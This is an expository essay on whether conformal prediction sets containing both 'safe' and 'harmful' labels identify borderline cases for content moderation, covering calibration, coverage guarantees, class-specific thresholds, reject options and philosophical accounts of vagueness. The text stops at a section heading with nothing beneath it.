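# Conformal prediction sets that contain both "safe" and "harmful": do they identify borderline cases?

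## Prediction sets, coverage and borderline cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's score into a set of labels. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the method sizes the sets so that they contain the correct label at least that often. When the classifier sorts text into "safe" and "harmful", the set sometimes contains both labels. Some moderation systems treat these texts as borderline and escalate them to a human reviewer or a stricter check.

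Someone who has lost a key might ask a chatbot "How do people open a bike lock without the key?", and so might a thief. A classifier gives each item x a harm score h(x), a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the item is to be harmful. Suppose this request scores 0.45 and the conformal step outputs {safe, harmful}. The request may be a borderline case of "harmful", on which careful people could disagree, or the set may show only that this particular classifier separates such requests badly. In the first case a reviewer has a hard judgement to make, and in the second perhaps only a classifier error to correct. Deciding between the two takes some knowledge of how the method produces the set.

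### How the method builds a set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses one part of the labelled data to train the classifier and the other to set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure, which works as follows for two labels.

1. Train the classifier, then freeze it.
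2. Gather n labelled items that played no part in the training. These form the calibration set.
3. Give each calibration item a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the item's correct label. A harmful item with h = 0.9 scores 0.1. A safe item with h = 0.9 scores 0.9, because the classifier gave "safe" a probability of only 0.1. A high score marks a bad miss.
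4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.
5. For a new item, put into the set every label whose probability is at least 1−q. The probability of "harmful" is h(x), and the probability of "safe" is 1−h(x).

Step 5 never compares the two labels with each other. Each one faces the threshold alone, which is why both can pass.

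For example, suppose n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50, 0.57, 0.65 and 0.81, then q = 0.65. That score might come from a harmful request that the classifier gave only a 0.35 probability of being harmful, or from a safe one that it gave a 0.65 probability of being harmful. Either way, a label needs a probability of at least 0.35 to enter a set.

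| Harm score h | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "harmful" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | {safe} |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | {safe, harmful} |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | {harmful} |

The bike-lock request, at 0.45, gets both labels, as does every item with a harm score from 0.35 to 0.65.

With two labels, there are four possible prediction sets. A system can act automatically on the single-label sets, answering for {safe} and refusing for {harmful}. The two-label set is {safe, harmful}. The fourth is the empty set, which can occur when q is below one half but not at q = 0.65.

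At α = 0.1, the recipe needs at least nine calibration items. With eight, step 4 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the rule is to include every label. Every request would then get a two-label set, even a clearly safe one.

### The coverage guarantee and why it holds

Coverage is the rate at which the prediction set contains the correct label. The guarantee is that, for a new item,

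P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, good or bad, and for any finite n. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration items and the new item together would not change their joint distribution. Items drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The condition also holds if someone shuffles 20 labelled requests, sets one aside as the "new" item and calibrates on the other 19.

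The proof is a counting argument about ranks. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and s* the nonconformity score of the new item's correct label. We don't know s* when the item arrives, but it has a definite value. A label enters the set exactly when its probability is at least 1−q, which means its score, one minus that probability, is at most q. The correct label therefore enters the set exactly when s* ≤ q, so coverage is the probability that s* ≤ q.

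Suppose for now that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. Because the items are exchangeable, the new item's score s* is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n+1. The k-th smallest calibration score is q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. If s* has rank k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so q lies above it. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including q. So s* ≤ q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), this probability is at least 1−α.

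In the example, the new request's score is equally likely to take any of 20 places, and its correct label is in the set for 18 of them, so coverage is 90%. If no scores tie, coverage cannot exceed 1−α by more than 1/(n+1), because rounding up adds less than one place. Counting places also explains the "+1" in the recipe. With ten calibration items, the recipe uses the tenth smallest score. Although nine is 90% of ten, the new item's score would fall at or below the ninth smallest in only 9 of 11 places, or about 82% of the time.

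Tied scores can only raise coverage. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), a paper on forecasting financial risk, shows this with a proof that breaks ties at random. The paper also notes that its proof does not assume that the financial data in the study are exchangeable. This matters to anyone who uses the theorem, because the proof cannot show that a particular dataset meets the theorem's conditions.

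Exchangeability is also the reason for freezing the classifier. Training pushes the classifier towards the right answers on its training items, so those items would tend to have lower nonconformity scores than new ones, and calibrating on them would make q too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the usual formal condition that the training data are independent of both the calibration data and the new item.

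Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer get the main credit for conformal prediction, and their book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2022, first published in 2005) gives the full theory. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk and Gammerman developed the framework with Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999, the split version followed in 2002 with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, and Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003. Vovk had been a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, and the nonconformity score descends from Kolmogorov-style work on random sequences. In a long string of 0s with a lone 1, a short computer program can easily single out the 1 but not any particular 0. A nonconformity score likewise measures how much an item and its label stick out from the rest.

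### What 90% coverage promises about one request

The 90% guarantee is an average over draws of the calibration set and the new item, which statisticians call marginal coverage. It is not a 90% assurance about the bike-lock request in particular. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) describes the output as a set-valued rule with a marginal guarantee and stresses that the rule does not supply a probability distribution for the item. The paper also proves that the rule can return different sets for the same input when the mix of calibration items differs, even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

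Coverage is an average over all requests, so it can be high even when one class is covered poorly. If a tenth of all requests are harmful, a system whose sets always contain the correct label for safe requests and never for harmful ones still has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example with two groups of people in the same proportions. They add that coverage of at least 1−α for every individual input is impossible to guarantee in general, and that the simple score in step 3 tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Setting a separate threshold for each class partly addresses this by guaranteeing coverage separately for safe and harmful items.

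Coverage also varies from one calibration set to the next. Vovk showed that the coverage a fixed calibration set gives over unlimited new items is a draw from a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 19 calibration items and α = 0.1, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9, but there is about an 8% chance that the actual coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration items, which typically brings coverage to between 88% and 92%.

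When there are only two possible labels, a set that contains both always includes the correct one, so all the errors that α allows must fall on the other requests. Suppose 30% of requests get two-label sets, none get an empty set, and coverage is exactly 90%. The misses, which are 10% of all requests, then fall on the 70% with single-label sets, so one in seven of those sets is wrong. The coverage guarantee holds for the whole stream of requests, and the two-label sets automatically help to meet it.

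The theorem does not require the two-label sets to fall on the difficult requests. If a classifier returns h = 0.5 for everything, every calibration score is 0.5 and so is q. Both labels then reach the threshold for every request, so every set contains both labels and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates state that good sets should be small for easy inputs and large for hard ones, and that the coverage guarantee does not imply this. Whether it happens depends on the classifier and the nonconformity score.

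The theorem also assumes that each item has a correct label. Someone has labelled every request in the calibration set "safe" or "harmful", and the guarantee concerns those labels and the one that the same process would give to the next request. This assumption causes no difficulty for a photograph of a squirrel, but whether a request is harmful may not always have a settled answer.

### Vague words and borderline cases

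A vague predicate is a word with clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases, where neither verdict seems settled. For "bald", Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, offers Picasso as a clear case and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear non-case. Some people between them are borderline cases because neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use it fixes an exact number of hairs.

"Harmful" is vague in a similar way to "bald". A request for help poisoning a colleague is clearly harmful and a request for a soup recipe clearly isn't, but there is no agreed amount of risk, insult or damage at which a request becomes harmful. "Harmful" is also more complicated than "bald" because it depends on how bad the damage would be, how likely it is, who suffers it, and how much the answer adds to what anyone can find in a library. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, notes that words of this kind are vague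 about which features count and how to weigh them, as well as where to set a cut-off.

Angelopoulos and Bates ran a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used a one-sided variant of the method above, which calibrates only on non-toxic comments, limits the share of non-toxic comments it flags to 10%, and never returns two labels. It caught 70% of the toxic comments. It let through a French comment telling another user that his provocative little speech had "no more effect on me than a rabbit fart on an oilcloth". The dataset labels this comment "toxic", meaning abusive. A reader could defend that label, but could also defend calling the remark a colourful brush-off.

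The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case is unclear under some methods of inquiry but can be settled by others. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to people who only look at him, but his mother may settle the matter by calculating his body mass index. No possible method of inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case, so the uncertainty may come from the concept. The bike-lock request might be a relative case, if the policy permits help to owners and the chatbot can find out that the asker owns the bike. The rabbit comment may be an absolute case, since someone could read the whole exchange, learn everything about both users, and still be unsure whether it is "toxic".

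Ambiguity is another source of doubt that is easily confused with vagueness. "How do I take out my neighbour?" could be about dinner or about a crime, and the asker can clear this up by saying which they meant. According to the encyclopedia entry, a speaker cannot settle a borderline case this way, because the word's ordinary sense contains no sharp line for them to choose. A classifier might well score an ambiguous request, a vague one and a merely unfamiliar one all at 0.45.

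People often classify borderline cases inconsistently. Égré cites a 1978 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg on everyday categories. People readily call a car a vehicle, but they disagree about whether an elevator is one, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions. This suggests that asking several people and looking at how their answers split is a rough test for borderline cases that does not depend on any classifier.

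### Hart's core and penumbra

Moderation policies are rules, and lawyers have long considered how to apply a rule when its words don't clearly cover a case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set the terms of the modern discussion in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words must have a "core of settled meaning", or nobody could use them to communicate a rule. Around the core is a "penumbra of debatable cases", where the word neither obviously applies nor is obviously ruled out, and human invention keeps adding new cases.

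Hart's account of how to decide penumbral cases fits escalation fairly well. Logic cannot classify such a case, because facts do not come labelled. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and a sensible decision considers the rule's purposes. Hart says a mechanical judge typically ignores that a case is in the penumbra and treats it as a standard one. His example is a law against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, applied to a stolen aeroplane. A device that reliably picked out penumbral requests would help a moderation team avoid this mistake. Hart was just as firm that the core is real, and wrote that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines."

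His critic Lon Fuller doubted that words alone could fix even the core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. The same objection applies to classifiers that rely on wording. A request can match the vocabulary of clear cases closely enough to get a confident score and a single label, even when the policy's purpose leaves it unclear whether the request is harmful. If this happens often, a system that escalates only two-label sets will miss some of the cases that most need human review.

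Égré writes that vagueness recurs in machine classification when two classes get close scores, and that even with just two classes the verdict depends on a probability threshold set partly by weighing costs and benefits. The bike-lock request, with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, could therefore be a borderline case, but the close scores alone don't show that it is. Angelopoulos and Bates write that prediction sets grow "when the model is uncertain or the image is intrinsically hard", and the disagreement over two-label sets is largely about which of these such a set indicates.

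On one view, a two-label set marks a borderline case that a person should decide, because the method could exclude neither label against a calibrated standard. On the opposing view, the set shows only that one classifier, with one calibration set and one choice of α, failed to exclude either label, which can happen with a request that any competent person would classify at once. On a third view, prediction sets can track contested items if their builders calibrate them on how people split over each item instead of on a single label treated as correct.

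## The case for treating a two-label set as a borderline case

A moderation team has a policy, some requests that people have labelled under it, a classifier and a limited number of reviewers. It has to choose which new requests a person should see, even though nobody has settled what "harmful" means. On the operational view, a request is borderline when the system cannot rule out either label at the error rates the team has accepted.

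If a borderline case is defined as one whose prediction set contains both labels, a program can identify it with two comparisons per request. An outsider with the calibration file can recompute the thresholds and check that the team used them. The definition also comes with error rates, so a manager who finds the review queue too long can work out how much those rates would rise if it were shorter. Defining a borderline case as one on which competent speakers hesitate may be a better account of vagueness, but nobody could apply that definition to 10,000 requests a day.

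The labels do depend on somebody's interpretation of "harmful". The operational view leaves that interpretation to the people who write and apply the policy, and it doesn't assume that the word has or lacks a sharp boundary. Statisticians use "ambiguous" in much the same way. Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, developed the theory for two classes, with a classifier that has an ambiguous region where the classification "needs further investigation". Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, assume that every item truly belongs to one class, and they call an item ambiguous when its class is hard to determine. In the terms of the previous section, these are relative borderline cases, which more inquiry could settle. Escalating an item is a way to inquire further, so this modest sense of "borderline" is enough to justify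 it.

### Two error rates, two thresholds

Letting a harmful request through and refusing a safe one are different mistakes, but a single α limits only their combined rate. Harmful requests are usually the rare class, and Sadinle and colleagues show how poorly a rare class can be covered. In their example, 95% of items belong to one class and 5% to the other. Each item is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for the common class and 1 for the rare one. At a total coverage of about 96%, the best possible classifier covers 99% of the common class but only about 32% of the rare one.

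The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, with an error rate αₕ for harmful items and αₛ for safe ones. The nonconformity score is 1−h for a harmful item and h for a safe one. Applying the previous section's recipe to only the harmful calibration items with αₕ gives a threshold qₕ, and applying it to only the safe ones with αₛ gives qₛ. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the system doesn't know a new item's class, so it has to test each label against that label's threshold. "Harmful" enters the set if 1−h ≤ qₕ, or equivalently h ≥ 1−qₕ. "Safe" enters if h ≤ qₛ.

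Suppose calibration gives qₕ = 0.7 and qₛ = 0.6. The prediction set then includes "harmful" when h is at least 0.3 and "safe" when h is at most 0.6. Requests below 0.3 get {safe}, requests above 0.6 get {harmful}, and requests from 0.3 to 0.6 get both labels and go to a reviewer. The bike-lock request has h = 0.45, so it goes to a reviewer.

The counting argument for coverage now applies within each class, so a harmful request's set includes "harmful" with probability at least 1−αₕ, whatever the safe requests look like. Sadinle and colleagues interpret the procedure as a pair of hypothesis tests. The system drops "harmful" only when a request scores lower than nearly all the known harmful ones, and drops "safe" only when it scores higher than nearly all the known safe ones. A two-label set means that neither test rejected.

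Each class needs enough calibration items of its own. The method requires (n+1)α to be at least 1, so an error rate of 5% on harmful requests needs at least 19 harmful examples, and 2% on safe requests needs at least 49 safe ones. With only 18 harmful examples, the system could never answer a request automatically. Nineteen is enough for the guarantee, but the actual error rate could be far from 5% because the threshold is the lowest harm score among the 19. By the Beta distribution from the previous section, this threshold has a 13.5% chance of letting through more than 10% of harmful requests. With 1,000 harmful examples, the share let through will typically be between about 3.5% and 6.5%.

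If 2% of traffic is harmful, a team labelling random requests would have to label about 50,000 to find 1,000 harmful examples. Class-conditional calibration gives each class its own threshold, so the team can collect harmful examples separately, in any proportion, and label fewer requests. The harmful examples must still resemble the harmful requests that will actually arrive, and examples invented by testers may not.

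### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

If 2% of 10,000 requests are harmful, there are 200 harmful requests and 9,800 safe ones. With αₕ = 5% and αₛ = 2%, the system will answer at most 10 harmful requests (5% of 200) and refuse at most 196 safe ones (2% of 9,800), on average over calibration sets and traffic. The guarantee provides only these two limits. The classifier determines how many requests land in the band and how many harmful ones the system refuses outright. The table shows one invented but plausible split in which both limits are reached.

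| Harm score | Prediction set | Action | Safe requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | {safe} | Answer | 8,704 | 10 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | {safe, harmful} | Review | 900 | 60 |
| Above 0.6 | {harmful} | Refuse | 196 | 130 |

Only 10 of the 8,714 automatic answers are mistakes, but 196 of the 326 automatic refusals, or 60%, are of safe requests. Even if the band held no harmful requests, the system would still refuse more safe requests (196) than harmful ones (190). Safe requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on safe requests produces about as many wrong refusals as there are harmful requests.

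If a team wanted at most one refusal in ten to be wrong and still made 130 right refusals, it could make only 14 wrong ones. That requires an αₛ of about 0.15%, thirteen times stricter than before. Tightening αₛ also raises the upper cut-off above 0.6, which moves some of the 130 right refusals into the review band, so αₛ would have to be even lower. Some teams will conclude that {harmful} sets should go to a person, like the two-label sets, instead of triggering a refusal. The arithmetic doesn't settle that choice, but it lets a team see the tradeoff before launch.

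Under marginal coverage there is a simple formula for the error rate among automatic decisions. Let D be the share of requests that get two-label sets, and suppose that there are no empty sets. All the misses then fall on single-label sets, as the previous section explained. If misses make up α of all requests and single-label sets make up 1−D, the error rate among automatic decisions is

α / (1 − D).

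If coverage is higher than the target, this rate is an upper limit. At α = 10%, it is 10% when no requests go to review, 20% when half do, and 50% when four-fifths do.

The last figure is what a classifier gives when its harm scores are random. Suppose each class has an error rate of 10%. The system drops "harmful" from the lowest tenth of scores and "safe" from the highest tenth, so 80% of requests get both labels. Coverage is the promised 90%, but the automatic decisions on the remaining 20% are right only half the time on average. Coverage reported without D can therefore badly mislead an auditor, which is an argument for publishing both.

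The formula also works with two error rates if α is replaced by the overall share of misses. In the table, that share is 206 in 10,000, or 2.06%, and D is 9.6%, so the error rate among automatic decisions is 2.06% / (1 − 0.096), or about 2.3%. This rate is low despite a 60% error rate among refusals because answers are much more common. The team should calculate the error rates for answers and refusals separately.

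Some teams may prefer to cap the error rate among automatic decisions directly. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method for this, called selective classification, and demonstrate it on an image classifier that answers only when its top probability passes a cut-off. The method starts from the strictest cut-off and relaxes it. At each step it uses calibration data to compute a pessimistic estimate of the error rate among the items that pass, and it stops before that estimate exceeds α. The ordinary conformal proof doesn't cover this method, because the error rate among accepted items can go up or down as the cut-off moves. The guarantee holds with a probability, such as 90%, that the team must also choose and explain.

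### Chow's rule and hand-set bands

Leaving hard cases undecided is much older than conformal prediction. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item, meaning decline to classify it. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and c to a rejection. If the probability that a request is harmful is p, the expected loss is 1−p for answering "harmful" and p for answering "safe". Rejecting has the lowest expected loss when both of these exceed c, which happens when p is between c and 1−c. With c = 0.2, the system answers "safe" when p is below 0.2, answers "harmful" when p is above 0.8, and rejects in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the rule requires only knowing which side of each cut-off p is on, so p =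 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same answer.

Chow's rule extends easily to moderation, where the two mistakes are not equally bad. Let the loss be r for a review, a for answering a harmful request, and b for wrongly refusing a safe one. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, answering has an average loss of p × a and refusing has an average loss of (1−p) × b, so review has the lowest loss when p is between r/a and 1−r/b. A band from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore requires r/a = 0.3 and r/b = 0.4. If the harm score were a true probability, a team using that band would be treating one harmful answer as only 3.3 times as bad as one review, and one wrong refusal as 2.5 times as bad. Few teams would accept the first figure if the harmful answers included instructions for poisoning someone.

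Sadinle and colleagues object that the cost of a rejection in Chow's approach lacks direct practical meaning and may be hard for practitioners to choose. Error rates are easier to state and check, which helps a team that has to answer to a regulator or an executive. But the calculation above shows that a pair of error rates that looks reasonable can imply strange costs. A team can convert between error rates and costs in a few minutes, and can change the error rates before launch if it dislikes the costs they imply.

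Chow also showed that the error rate can be computed from the rejection rate alone. If relaxing c from 0.20 to 0.21 releases 300 more items for automatic decision, each has a 20–21% chance of being decided wrongly, so the change adds between 60 and 63 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without labeling any items. This works only if p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, which used remote-sensing images, found that when the probabilities contain errors, separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's rule. Modern classifiers' probabilities nearly always contain errors, so this finding gives some support for class-specific thresholds from outside the conformal literature.

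The simplest alternative is a hand-set band, where an engineer decides that any score from 0.4 to 0.6 looks uncertain and sends those requests to review. With the classifier in the worked example, that band would let through harmful requests scoring from 0.3 to 0.4, and nobody would know how many until someone counted them on labelled data. Counting them on a few thousand fresh examples removes most of the conformal method's advantage, because the small correction for sample size hardly matters at that scale. The conformal method still derives its cut-offs from stated error rates, so there is a documented reason for each number. It also makes it easier to replace the classifier, since scores of 0.4 and 0.6 may then mean something quite different, but rerunning the calibration restores the stated rates.

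Other versions of the reject option fix other quantities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares Chow's cost-based model with two more. One maximizes the share of items accepted while capping their error rate, and the other minimizes the error rate for a fixed share accepted. The fixed-share model suits a team with limited review capacity. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, likewise build sets that control exactly how often the system classifies automatically. Under class-conditional coverage, the required error rates determine the length of the review queue, which on some days may be more than the reviewers can read.

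### The smallest review queue for given error rates

Any method can meet its error rates by sending everything to review, so the operational view depends on some assurance that the review queue is no longer than necessary. Lei posed this as an optimisation problem in which each class is assigned a region of requests that receive its label. The regions must meet the stated error rates and together cover every request, and their overlap, where requests get both labels, should be as small as possible. The solution uses two cut-offs on the true probability that a request is harmful. Requests below the lower cut-off get only "safe", requests above the upper one get only "harmful", and those between get both.

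An invented example shows why cut-offs on that probability are best. Suppose the 10,000 requests fall into four groups:

| Group | Requests | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 4 |
| B | 1,500 | 6 |
| C | 500 | 10 |
| D | 2,000 | 180 |

The error rate for harmful requests allows the system to clear 10 of them by mistake. It could use this allowance on group C and clear 500 requests, or on groups A and B and clear 7,500. For a fixed allowance, the system always clears the most requests by starting with those least likely to be harmful, which amounts to setting a cut-off on the probability of harm. The same reasoning, starting with the requests most likely to be harmful, gives the upper cut-off. Lei's proof extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic statistical result that uses this kind of ordering to find the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms.

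Sadinle and colleagues generalised the result to any number of classes. They showed that, for given class-specific error rates, the sets with the smallest average size include every label whose probability reaches the threshold for its class. They also proved that sets calibrated with split conformal prediction keep their coverage guarantee at every sample size, and that these sets approach the optimal ones as the data grow if the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones.

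Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, note that the version with a single threshold gives the smallest sets only if the predicted probabilities are correct. They add that this condition does not hold in practice, though the sets are still small. With two classes and two thresholds, it is enough for the harm scores to put requests in the same order as the true probabilities. Calibration will then place the thresholds correctly even when the scores are far off. If a classifier scores an innocent chemistry question above a disguised request for a weapon, it breaks the order, and the queue of two-label requests grows beyond the minimum, though the error rates still hold. Wang and Qiao (2018), in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines*, observe that estimating the probabilities can be harder than classifying, especially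 when each item has many features, so they train a classifier to find the two boundaries directly.

For a given ordering of requests, a two-label band is the shortest queue that meets the team's error rates. This is a strong argument for the operational view, stronger than any a hand-set band can offer, but it is only about efficiency. A request falls in the band because the calibration data contain both harmful and safe requests with similar scores, and the proofs hold whether or not people disagree about it.

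A good classifier can also, awkwardly, give a request near the middle neither label. Suppose that 95% of harmful calibration requests score at least 0.7 and 98% of safe ones score at most 0.4. "Harmful" then requires a probability of at least 0.7 and "safe" at least 0.6, so a new request at 0.55 gets neither label. No request can get both, because its two probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to less than 1, so every request got at least one label. Sadinle and colleagues prove that with two classes, prediction sets can include two-label sets or empty sets, but not both.

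Requests in the gap score in the middle of the scale, and most people would expect a system to escalate them. A rule that escalates only two-label sets would send none of them to a reviewer, and it would fail because the classifier had improved. Lei's solution gives those requests an arbitrary class. Sadinle and colleagues criticise this because it puts a single label on items that may be ambiguous and hides the fact that the team could have set stricter error rates. They suggest filling the gap with an ordinary classifier's best guess or lowering the thresholds until the gap closes. Neither is ideal for moderation, since with two classes both can end in a single cut-off and an empty review queue. It is simpler to escalate empty sets as well, or to tighten the error rates until a two-label band reappears.

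### What the reviewer learns from the set

With many classes, a prediction set narrows the possibilities, for example to {3, 5} or {4, 9} for an unclear handwritten digit. Sadinle and colleagues tested their method on 2,007 images of digits from American zip codes. The labels 3 and 5 appeared together in 109 sets and 4 and 9 in 55, while 6 and 7 never did. They compared their method with a reject rule set to the same 98% coverage, counting a rejection as a set of all ten digits. The average set had 1.27 labels under their method and 2.09 under the reject rule. They also show examples of images that got several labels, and judge many of them ambiguous "even to the human eye". This is encouraging for the operational view, but they picked the examples themselves and didn't have a panel of readers judge them.

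With two classes, prediction sets lose their advantage over rejection. A set of all the labels is the same as a rejection, so {safe, harmful} flags a request for review without indicating which label to favor.

Trials that gave people prediction sets are of limited use to moderation teams. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a pre-registered randomised trial published by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. In another 2024 experiment, by Dongping Zhang and colleagues, people labelled images with different kinds of help. On easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the classifier's top guess or guesses, and sometimes worse, but they helped on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. Small sets help because they rule out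 most of the wrong answers. A set containing both "safe" and "harmful" rules out none, so these trials tested a different kind of help.

Two-label sets can still help decide which requests reviewers should read. In the worked example, 6.25% of the requests in the queue are harmful, compared with 2% of all traffic and 0.1% of the requests the system answers automatically. A reviewer therefore finds about three times as many harmful requests per hour in the queue as in a random sample. But a reviewer who marked everything in the queue "safe" without reading it would still be right 94% of the time, and after a few weeks some reviewers may come close to doing that. Showing them the harm score or the relevant policy clause would give them something to reason from, though they might simply follow the score.

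## The objection that a two-label set shows only the classifier's uncertainty

The main objection to the operational view is that whether a request gets two labels depends on the classifier, the nonconformity score and α, none of which is a fact about the request. When a moderation team replaces its classifier and recalibrates at the same α, some requests leave the review queue and others join it, though neither the requests nor the policy has changed. With the basic method, which uses one threshold for both labels, an accurate enough classifier produces no two-label sets.

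### Two labels or none

Both labels reach the threshold of 1−q when h ≥ 1−q and 1−h ≥ 1−q, which together mean

1−q ≤ h ≤ q.

No harm score satisfies this if q is below 0.5. There is then a band in which neither label reaches the threshold:

q < h < 1−q.

At q = 0.65, the bike-lock request (h = 0.45) got both labels. At q = 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7 to be included, so the same request with the same score gets the empty set.

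Two-label sets appear, roughly, only when the classifier's error rate exceeds α. The classifier is wrong about a calibration item when it gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, so the item's nonconformity score is above 0.5. With 999 calibration items and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest score, with 99 scores ranked above it. If the classifier is wrong about 99 items or fewer, q is at most 0.5, and no request gets both labels unless it scores exactly 0.5. If it is wrong about 100 or more, q is above 0.5 and requests in the middle band get both.

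Empty sets appear because coverage can't rise much above its target. Unless scores tie, the method has to miss the correct label for about one request in ten at α = 10%. A classifier that is wrong about only 4% of requests doesn't make enough mistakes to account for all of these misses, so the rest come from empty sets, which always miss. If α is 20% and 20% of items get empty sets, *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) takes this as a strong sign that most of the other predictions are correct.

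Changing α has the same effect as changing the classifier. In the first worked example, three of the 19 calibration scores are above 0.5, so the classifier's error rate on them is about 16%. The table applies the recipe to all 19 scores at five values of α.

| α | q | Set for the bike-lock request (h = 0.45) | Harm scores that do not get a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | {safe, harmful} | 0.35 to 0.65 |
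| 15% | 0.57 | {safe, harmful} | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.50 | {safe} | 0.50 only |
| 25% | 0.44 | Empty | Between 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.38 | Empty | Between 0.38 and 0.62 |

The band in the last column shrinks almost to nothing and then widens again. If a team escalates both two-label and empty sets, tolerating more errors would first shorten its review queue and then lengthen it.

The method can also give a result for every α at once. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes the p-value of a label, which is the share of nonconformity scores, including the label's own, that are at least as high as the label's. For the bike-lock request, "safe" has a p-value of 5/20 = 25% and "harmful" has 4/20 = 20%. A label enters the set when its p-value exceeds α, so the request gets both labels when α is below 20%, only "safe" from 20% up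 to 25%, and no label at 25% or above. A reviewer who saw both p-values would know how much the set depended on the choice of α.

### Spam messages and tumours

Two runs of one experiment can differ in whether they produce two-label sets or empty ones. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied the shared-threshold method to 4,601 messages that were either spam or ordinary email, with α = 5%. He trained on 2,602 messages, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, using eight random seeds that changed both the split and the training of the classifier. With one seed, 2.7% of the test messages got both labels and none got an empty set. With another, 2.7% got an empty set and none got both labels. Three of the eight runs produced two-label sets but no empty ones, and the other five produced empty sets but no two-label ones. The classifier's error rate happened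 to be close to 5%, so both kinds were rare and which kind appeared depended on chance.

Separate thresholds for the two classes didn't remove the switch between two-label and empty sets. Of Vovk's runs with class-conditional calibration, four produced two-label sets, three produced empty sets and one produced neither. If a single cut-off on the score can meet both error rates, the gap described in the previous section replaces the two-label band.

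Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, applied conformal prediction to 569 breast tumours, each malignant or benign. Their method used a Bayesian model of 30 measurements of cell nuclei and didn't set data aside for calibration. At α = 20%, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, 18.6% of the conformal sets were empty and none contained both labels. Only 0.2% of the single-label sets were wrong, so the empty sets accounted for nearly all the misses.

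They also built sets directly from the same model's probabilities, choosing for each tumour the smallest set with a total probability of at least 80%. This rule can't return an empty set, and it returned both labels for 5.9% of tumours. The other rule, with the same data, model and 80% target, returned both labels for none. The difference comes from the rules, so neither figure is a count of the unclear tumours.

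On 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, 7.0% of the conformal sets were empty and 0.3% had two labels, while the rule based directly on probabilities gave two labels to 31.2%. The recordings with empty sets mostly had predicted probabilities around 0.5, and they would have received both labels if q had been high enough.

### What a different nonconformity score would change

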